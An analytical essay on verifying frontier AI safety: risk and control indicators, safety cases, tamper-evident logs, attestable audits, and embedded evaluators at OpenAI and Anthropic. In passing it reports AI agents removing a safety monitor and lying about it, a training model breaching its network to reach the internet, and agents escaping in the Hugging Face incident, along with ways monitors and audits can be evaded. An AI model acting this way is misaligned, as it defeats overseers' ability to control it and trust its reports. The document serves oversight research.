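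Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not monitor all training and use of models with tools. This is sensible when monitoring capacity is limited, if OpenAI guessed the risks correctly. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was monitoring frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools. "Most" might mean 60% or 99%, and an outsider would also want to know what kind of use was not monitored.

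### Indicators of danger and of control

The self-driving car industry has a more developed practice. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold and tests one claim in a safety case. For example, engineers might claim that a car always detects pedestrians from at least 50 metres away in daylight. The indicator would count the times the car detected one later than that. A late detection would make the claim false even if the car stopped comfortably, nobody was hurt and the crash statistics didn't change. The engineers would then have to find out whether the car is faulty or whether it never needed 50 metres, and fix the car or revise the safety case.

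An ordinary performance figure, such as miles driven per crash, can get worse for a year without contradicting anything the company has claimed.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts older ideas from risk management to AI developers. A key risk indicator measures potential danger, for instance through a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The developer first decides how much risk it will tolerate, then sets paired thresholds in advance, so that if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must already have reached another.

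A simple calculation shows why they belong together. Suppose N people a year try to misuse a model for a cyberattack, a share L of them get past the safeguards, and each of those has a chance s of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks a year is N × L × s. With 1,000 attempts, 5% getting through and a 2% chance of success, that is one a year. If a new model raises s to 10%, the developer has to cut L from 5% to 1% to stay at one a year.

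Nobody knows the number of attempts, so these figures are less precise than they look. If the true number is 10,000, there will be ten successful attacks rather than one. But the comparison between the two models holds for any number of attempts, as long as it is the same for both. If a model makes attackers five times as likely to succeed, its safeguards must let through a fifth as many attempts to keep the risk the same. The developer can therefore be quite wrong about the absolute risk and still know how much its safeguards have to improve, though this doesn't help it decide whether the original level of risk was tolerable.

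### Safety cases that change with their indicators

Engineers often set out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. Lee and colleagues describe a claim as a true-or-false statement, evidence as something like a test result, and an argument as the reasoning that links them. The fictional developer's four indicators fit fairly neatly into its safety case. Coverage and late reviews test the claim that every version is reviewed before use. Planted faults test the claim that a review would reveal a danger, and overrides test the claim that a dangerous version stays out of use.

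If the catch rate falls to 70%, the claim about revealing dangers and the conclusion that depends on it both lose their support, even if coverage remains at 100%. A safety case that is never updated would still include the conclusion that the system is safe. Lee and colleagues propose software that adds new test and monitoring results to the case each time developers change or test the system. A government body or accredited third party would then check that the case is complete and the evidence authentic, and a registry would keep each validated version so that auditors could see what had changed.

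Automatic updates can refresh the numbers without anyone reconsidering the argument. Suppose the safety case assumes that models behave the same in tests as in use, and a new model learns to recognise tests. Every indicator may remain acceptable or even improve. Someone therefore has to review the assumptions as well as the figures.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to the context in which a company deploys the system. If an engineer gives a reviewed model access to the internet, that changes the context even though the weights stay the same, so the existing safety case may no longer apply.

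### What "continuous" requires

Nobody can check everything all the time, and much of a company doesn't change fast enough to need it. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of each check to the speed of what it covers:

- Governance, safety culture, security and procedures for responding to incidents change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year may be enough.
- Training runs, releases and serious incidents are events, and each can trigger its own review.
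- The behaviour of deployed models, their settings and the ways people use them can change daily, so software has to monitor them continuously and raise an alarm when they move outside agreed limits.

The fictional developer can roughly estimate the effect of checking less often. If the software that blocks unreviewed versions breaks at a random moment, it will on average stay broken for half the interval between checks. At 2,000 decisions a year, about 1,000 would go through without the block under an annual check, about 20 under a weekly check and about four under a daily one. A check after every decision would catch the first one made without the block. The developer could match two logs that often, but a thorough review of its safety culture would take too much work.

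Brundage and colleagues also want an auditor's certificate to list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade if any of them changes materially. Aviation works a little like this, since an organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

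Deciding which changes are material is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI. If every change cancelled the certificate, the fictional developer would lose it eight times a day, and people would soon stop paying attention. If only a new model cancelled it, the certificate would still be valid after the engineer connected the old model to the internet. Companies that build products on someone else's model may not know that their safety case has expired because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier may update the model without telling them.

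Developers need to record decisions when they make them, and the records should be hard to alter afterwards. One method is to chain the entries in a log. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. The developer could still hide an edit by rebuilding the whole chain, unless it sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. Chaining doesn't prevent anyone from writing a false entry in the first place.

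AI agents, like employees, might tamper with a log. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A developer should keep its logs where the models it monitors can't reach them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI now recommends write-once storage for transcripts of its agents' activity. Brundage and colleagues include tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure only at the highest of their four grades of audit. They consider that grade infeasible today, but protecting a single log of release decisions is a much smaller job.

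Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting weeks or a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a more searching one $1 million or more, and continuous access with specialised technical checks several million dollars a year. A company that only just counts as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act bill spends about $330 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would take about 0.3% of that. Cost is a stronger objection to monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce output, and a rival that skipped it would save that expense. For the fictional developer's indicators, the only substantial extra work comes from the planted faults, which add 50 reviews to 2,000, or 2.5%.

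### Proving which test ran on which model

Developers and auditors each have something to hide from the other. The developer fears that its model's weights will leak, and the auditor fears that the test questions will end up in the model's training data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed a way to run a test without either side having to trust the other. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. In outline, it works like this:

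1. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The hardware proves that it is running that program and no other. The developer then supplies the encrypted model and the auditor the encrypted questions.
3. The hardware takes fingerprints of the program, the model and the questions, and runs the test.
4. It produces a statement containing the fingerprints and the result, and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
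5. Anyone can check the signature. If the developer later runs the model for customers in the same kind of sealed area, they can also check that it is the model that passed.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran common tests on Llama 3.1, which Meta lets anyone download. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried mutually protected evaluations on Nvidia chips, but Brundage and colleagues note that these trials used only small systems that were not in production.

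This answers much of the objection about trade secrets, since only the fingerprints and the score need to leave the sealed area. It does not show whether the questions were good or how many times the developer took the test. A company could test 20 slightly different versions and publish only the statement with the best score, so the auditor needs a log of every run.

The hardware can fail too. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from several of these systems, using inexpensive equipment attached to the machine's memory. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a developer would have if it hosted the machine itself. An audit meant to withstand a dishonest developer should therefore probably run on a machine in someone else's building.

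### What developers publish now

Developers already publish many numbers, but few that an outsider can follow over time.

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports regularly, but they consist mainly of written arguments about how large each risk is and why. A reader can compare the arguments from one report to the next, but can't plot the size of a risk over time.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, contain dozens of figures. They often compare a model with its predecessor on the same test, but these comparisons end when developers replace a test that has become too easy for their models. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem when shoppers stop buying a product such as typewriters, so they price the old and new baskets of goods side by side for a while. A developer could likewise run the old and new tests on the same few models before dropping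 the old one.

One safety measure can be compared across model releases. Bengio and colleagues report the share of prompt-injection attacks that succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. This share fell slightly over time, and the rates are comparable because the definition is the same for each model. But each model appears only once, shortly after its release, so the series cannot show whether a model's protection weakened as attackers got to know it.

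OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express reports that, under its guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that block a run, and have software pause a run automatically after a serious alarm. The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training, inside the company or outside. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to customers.

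OpenAI has also released some figures on how its controls performed. On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese news site IT之家. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

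These facts are useful, and the 11 days are fairly good evidence that OpenAI will make a sacrifice. But the 15 minutes is the time for one breach that the monitor caught. The number of staged breaches the monitor caught last month, and the time the slowest took, would be more informative. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, and Business Today reports that the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the monitoring because of this incident.

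OpenAI released its longest series on 22 November, in a work by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

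Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that all the models predicted the same snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training, so the series appears to measure the same thing throughout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Suppose an old model divides a file into 1,000 tokens with an average score of 0.90, for a total of 900. A new model that predicts the file equally well but divides it into 900 tokens would have the same total but an average of 1.00, and would look worse. OpenAI could avoid the problem by dividing the total by the number of characters. Mowshowitz also reports that the sample of code is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects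 the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, they don't have the code.

A measure can keep the same definition and still miss important progress. Log-perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download, using an index of scores from many tests called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among open-weight models with equal perplexity, the index still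 rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. He isn't sure that this holds for private models like OpenAI's.

| Published by developers | Subject | Repeated on a constant definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Risks of its models | Repeated every three to six months, but mainly as argument |
| System cards | Tests and safeguards of a new model | Partly; developers replace tests as models outgrow them |
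| Prompt-injection success within ten attempts | A safeguard | Yes, once for each model |
| Time to flag the September breach, 15 minutes | A control | No, one event |
| Alarm in the replay of the Hugging Face incident, 30 minutes | A control | No, one test |
| Time to stop a research model's output, 35 seconds | A control | No, one figure |
| Extra computing for monitoring, about 20% | Cost of a control | No, one estimate |
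| OpenAI's log-perplexity since GPT-3.5 | Capability | Apparently, with doubts about tokens |

The release of the perplexity series weakens the argument that trade secrets prevent developers from publishing indicators. Laboratories usually guard such data, and Pachocki admitted that it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The share of versions with a completed review would help a competitor far less. Some details should stay private, such as which planted faults the reviewers missed, because an attacker could use them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reasonable compromise from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects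 its conclusions.

OpenAI wants to use perplexity as a key risk indicator, though it doesn't use that term. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) describes a proposal of 30 November under which developers would agree on capability limits and have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing one. The first limit would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. There are already figures for capability, as The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. For control, there is only an example of a milestone, which is to develop a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Two developers at 0.70 could disagree in good faith about whether they had reached that milestone. There would be less room for disagreement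 if the limit required monitors to catch, say, 95% of staged sabotage attempts.

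## Who has to check the evidence?

If a developer reports that its monitors catch 95% of staged sabotage attempts, somebody has to check the figure. In most industries, the company under review chooses and pays its checker, and can hire a different one the next year. The best experiment on whether this matters involved factories in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat makes its more polluting plants hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and sends a report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to divide 473 plants at random into two groups. In the comparison group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the economists changed the rules for two years:

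- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could neither bargain over it nor withhold it.
- They sent other technical staff to repeat about a fifth of the auditors' readings, chosen at random.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

Audits under the old system were very unreliable. Auditors in the comparison group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

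Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer. The problem was therefore mostly the arrangement, not the character of particular auditors.

The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The reduction was modest, but the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

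Even though only a fifth of the readings were re-checked, an auditor who invented ten readings had about an 89% chance that someone would repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

The economists introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A second inspector could also measure the smoke from the same chimney with a standard instrument, but AI auditors often have no equivalent check. For example, no instrument can settle a disagreement about whether a model is deceptive. The lesson applies best to facts that someone can check again, such as whether the fictional developer completed a review before each first use. A second assessor could easily check a random fifth of those decisions against the server log.

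### Auditors on the payroll

Large companies also have internal auditors, who check the company's controls on behalf of its board. Gomez and colleagues explain that these auditors report directly to the board and are meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information. Their head, the chief audit executive, proposes what to examine, and the board approves the plan.

An internal auditor's reporting line matters because the people under review may be the auditor's own superiors. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the American telephone company WorldCom, found that the company had disguised about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the work. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee instead, and WorldCom fired Sullivan. The company's external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed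 the fraud.

Gomez and colleagues propose that an AI developer's internal auditors work at three levels. Model audits test whether dangerous-capability evaluations and filters work. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date fastest. System audits check the safeguards around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. Governance audits check who can stop a release and whether anyone can overrule them. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer, but they won't reveal that a model has learned to do something dangerous.

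A developer can staff its internal audit with its own employees, hire an outside firm for the whole job, or combine the two. Its own employees know the systems and pose less of a security risk, while an outside firm is usually more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The company can then give each person a different level of access. A specialist might inspect sensitive files in a "clean room", a controlled space that no copies may leave, while the rest of the team sees only the conclusions.

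Internal audit probably suits the fictional developer's release block very well, because an employee can test the block every week and notice if an engineer switches it off. But the company employs the auditor and normally keeps the findings private, so a board can ignore a finding it dislikes without anyone outside knowing. Gomez and colleagues also cite the concern that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. An internal auditor can therefore give a conscientious board much better information, but gives the public little reason to believe a board they already distrust.

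### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits, to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much it must take on trust. The grades used in ordinary audits, limited and reasonable assurance, describe the strength of a conclusion, but an AAL also considers how hard the company could have tried to mislead the auditor.

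The table applies the levels to the fictional developer. The example conclusions are illustrations.

| Level | Access | Duration and estimated cost | Can detect | Must take on trust | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Models and some non-public information | Weeks or a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Faults in a particular system | Much of what the company says about its records and practices | "We repeated the review of one version and found no dangerous capability." |
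| AAL-2 | More internal records, and interviews with staff | Months; $1 million or more | Gaps between policy and practice across the company | That the records are genuine and nothing important is missing | "Records and interviews support the claim that every version had a review." |
| AAL-3 | Continuous access with specialised technical checks | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Lapses soon after they occur, and many false records | That nobody has organised an elaborate deception | "Data we collected ourselves show a review before every first use this year." |
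| AAL-4 | All relevant systems, with tamper-evident logs throughout | Continuous; presumably more than AAL-3 | Deliberate deception large enough to matter | Very little | "We can rule out any material deception about which versions ran." |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they considered the best of current practice in January 2026, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and recommend research and trials to change this.

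AAL-2 would be a large improvement, but a company willing to forge its records might still pass, which is the possibility that worries critics most. That risk seems tolerable as long as the main danger is carelessness, which leaves traces in genuine records. AAL-2 would be inadequate for a treaty between rival governments, because each would have to assume that the other might cheat.

### METR at Anthropic

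An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic committed to such evaluators in September 2026. On 15 October it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Much like Brundage and colleagues, it reasoned that some of the relevant information has to stay confidential.

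Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the internal design of the models. Under the terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question these as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

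METR has the highest of three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

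These terms are much better than those of METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, in which METR relied mainly on the company's written answers. A reviewer with access to internal systems can look for documents that nobody thought to mention. The arrangement is arguably close to AAL-2, at least on paper.

The exclusion of model architecture is serious because a new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, which would weaken one of the main ways of monitoring it. The architecture is also among a developer's most valuable secrets. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk leads to disputes and redactions. A compromise might be to let one vetted METR employee inspect the architecture in a clean room and report only whether it makes the model harder to monitor.

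### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study or test AI models. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, it will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are worth an outsider's examination because each could turn out to be false. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can consult code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI.

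METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. A further assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's assessment in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, read the models' unedited written reasoning, and use some of their own tools. They have to ask for any further access, and will publish what they asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected their conclusions.

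Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would be helping to build the controls that an independent assessor should judge.

| Assessor and developer | Access | Choice of questions | Publication and redaction |
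|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk teams; no customer data, privileged information or architecture | Broad, covering risks, incidents and practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and records; approved employees | Four agreed claims about subversion | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
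| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR sets priorities within that run | OpenAI says reports will follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Controls its own report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Monitoring and debugging for OpenAI | Publishes some of what it learns |

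OpenAI's restrictions bar Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, even though these models can cause harm before any customer has seen them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and could act on them, but the public wouldn't know what the committee had learned. If a serious problem appeared only in an internal model, Transluce's public report might look entirely reassuring.

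Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken, but OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo talks to. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees are much less likely to volunteer a failure if the company has to be involved.

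Transluce's pilot should end in January 2027 and Apollo's assessment around March or later, so it will take a while to learn how the new terms work. An earlier pilot at OpenAI suggests how much such terms can matter. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found several vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what kind of redactions it had made. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood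 had not verified the fixes.

Reviewers also need enough time to use their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood had six days on site for a separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Six people working for four months should do better, provided that OpenAI answers their requests promptly.

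### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Critics say the November agreements don't fulfil this pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can approve members of some teams and that the terms differ widely between assessors. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's work will be less extensive than METR proposed in October.

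OpenAI replies that it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools, and that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying the assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI also says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls only for an outside assessment of controls.

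The critics are right that the agreements fall short of the pledge. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it negotiated. The lack of an industry standard is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had published a workable example a month earlier. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader and deeper access early in 2027. Mowshowitz also says the agreements fall short of the pledge, but he is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors and gave them valuable questions, and he hopes the agreements are a step towards meeting it.

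### The dismissed researchers

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

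OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to that person to disappear. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, adds that OpenAI alleged misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but he thinks most outside commentators believe the researchers.

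Outsiders can't tell who is right from what the two sides have published. Disappearing messages can be used to hide a leak, but many people who work on sensitive subjects use them routinely. An investigator would want to see the policy, any surviving messages and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules. If OpenAI had only warned those employees, the researchers' account would be much more plausible. The researchers addressed an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which could commission such an investigation and publish the conclusion without revealing the secrets.

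The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI has not cut ties, and METR was one of the four assessors it announced in November. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included open dialogue between internal and external safety researchers.

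The dismissals may still have damaged the evidence that evaluators can collect. Even if OpenAI was justified, an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so the safest course is to tell an evaluator as little as possible. Clear rules would help the company and its staff. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. An employee who follows a rule like that has a good defence, and the company can more easily prove that someone broke it.

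### Who should choose and pay?

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators. Neither used the random assignment or central payment that the economists tried in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act bill would do little to change this, because developers would still hire their auditors and retain a verifier, though from a licensed list.

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and office space. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious incentive to please the developer, but evaluators also need access to do their work. Transluce hopes for more access next year, and a harsh report might jeopardize that. Unpaid work also needs funding from somebody else, and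 a donor may own shares in a developer or have strong views about one.

The prospect of a lucrative deal can also influence an assessor. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is fairly good evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but few assessors could disregard an offer of that size. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues recommend both, and would apply the cooling-off period to people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop for the most agreeable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

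The Gujarat model would be the natural alternative. Developers would pay into a fund, and a regulator would set the fee and assign the assessor. The main difficulty is that only a few organisations can competently examine a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could do roughly the same job. Random assignment might send a biosecurity group to study deception. A new assessor also needs months to learn a developer's systems, so random reassignment every year would waste much of that work.

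A less drastic version seems practical now. A regulator or independent body could keep a list of qualified assessors for each subject and appoint one to each developer for, say, three years, at a fee fixed in advance. The developer could object to a person over security or a conflict of interest, but would have to give its reasons in writing. OpenAI could therefore still screen for those problems, as it can now through its right to approve Transluce's staff. A different assessor would then repeat a random sample of the work. These re-checks would be worth adding even if developers kept choosing their own assessors, because they would give assessors a reason not to be too lenient.

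### When the developer says no

Every developer will refuse some requests for information. Apollo accepts that OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The assessor then has to decide whether a refusal is evidence of a problem or just leaves a gap.

Courts sometimes treat a refusal to produce evidence as evidence against the party refusing, which lawyers call an adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't return them. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced the jewel. Financial auditors are more cautious. If a company denies them evidence that could matter, they qualify their opinion, or decline to give one if the gap could affect the accounts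 as a whole, but they don't conclude that the accounts are false.

A simple calculation shows when each approach makes sense. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem. A developer with such a problem would refuse a certain request 60% of the time, and one without it would refuse 30% of the time, to protect trade secrets. After a refusal, the chance of a problem is

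(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 33%

This is higher than before, but it hardly justifies an accusation. If developers with nothing to hide refused only 5% of the time, a refusal would raise the chance to 75%. An adverse inference is therefore reasonable only when developers with nothing to hide would rarely refuse.

This is a strong argument for agreeing in advance on a short list of what a developer may withhold. If the list covers only customer data, privileged documents and architecture, a refusal to hand over the release log is alarming. If it includes anything the developer considers intellectual property, almost any refusal has an innocent explanation, and the assessor learns little from it.

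Before drawing any conclusion, the assessor should look for another way to get the evidence. One member of the team could read the file on site, or the developer could run an agreed program on the data and share only the result. A signed statement from the company is a weaker substitute, for the same reasons that asking is weaker than inspecting. If no alternative works and the claim depends on the missing evidence, the assessor should give no opinion on that claim and explain why. For the fictional developer, the assessor might write, "We could not determine whether every version had a review, because the developer refused access to the server log."

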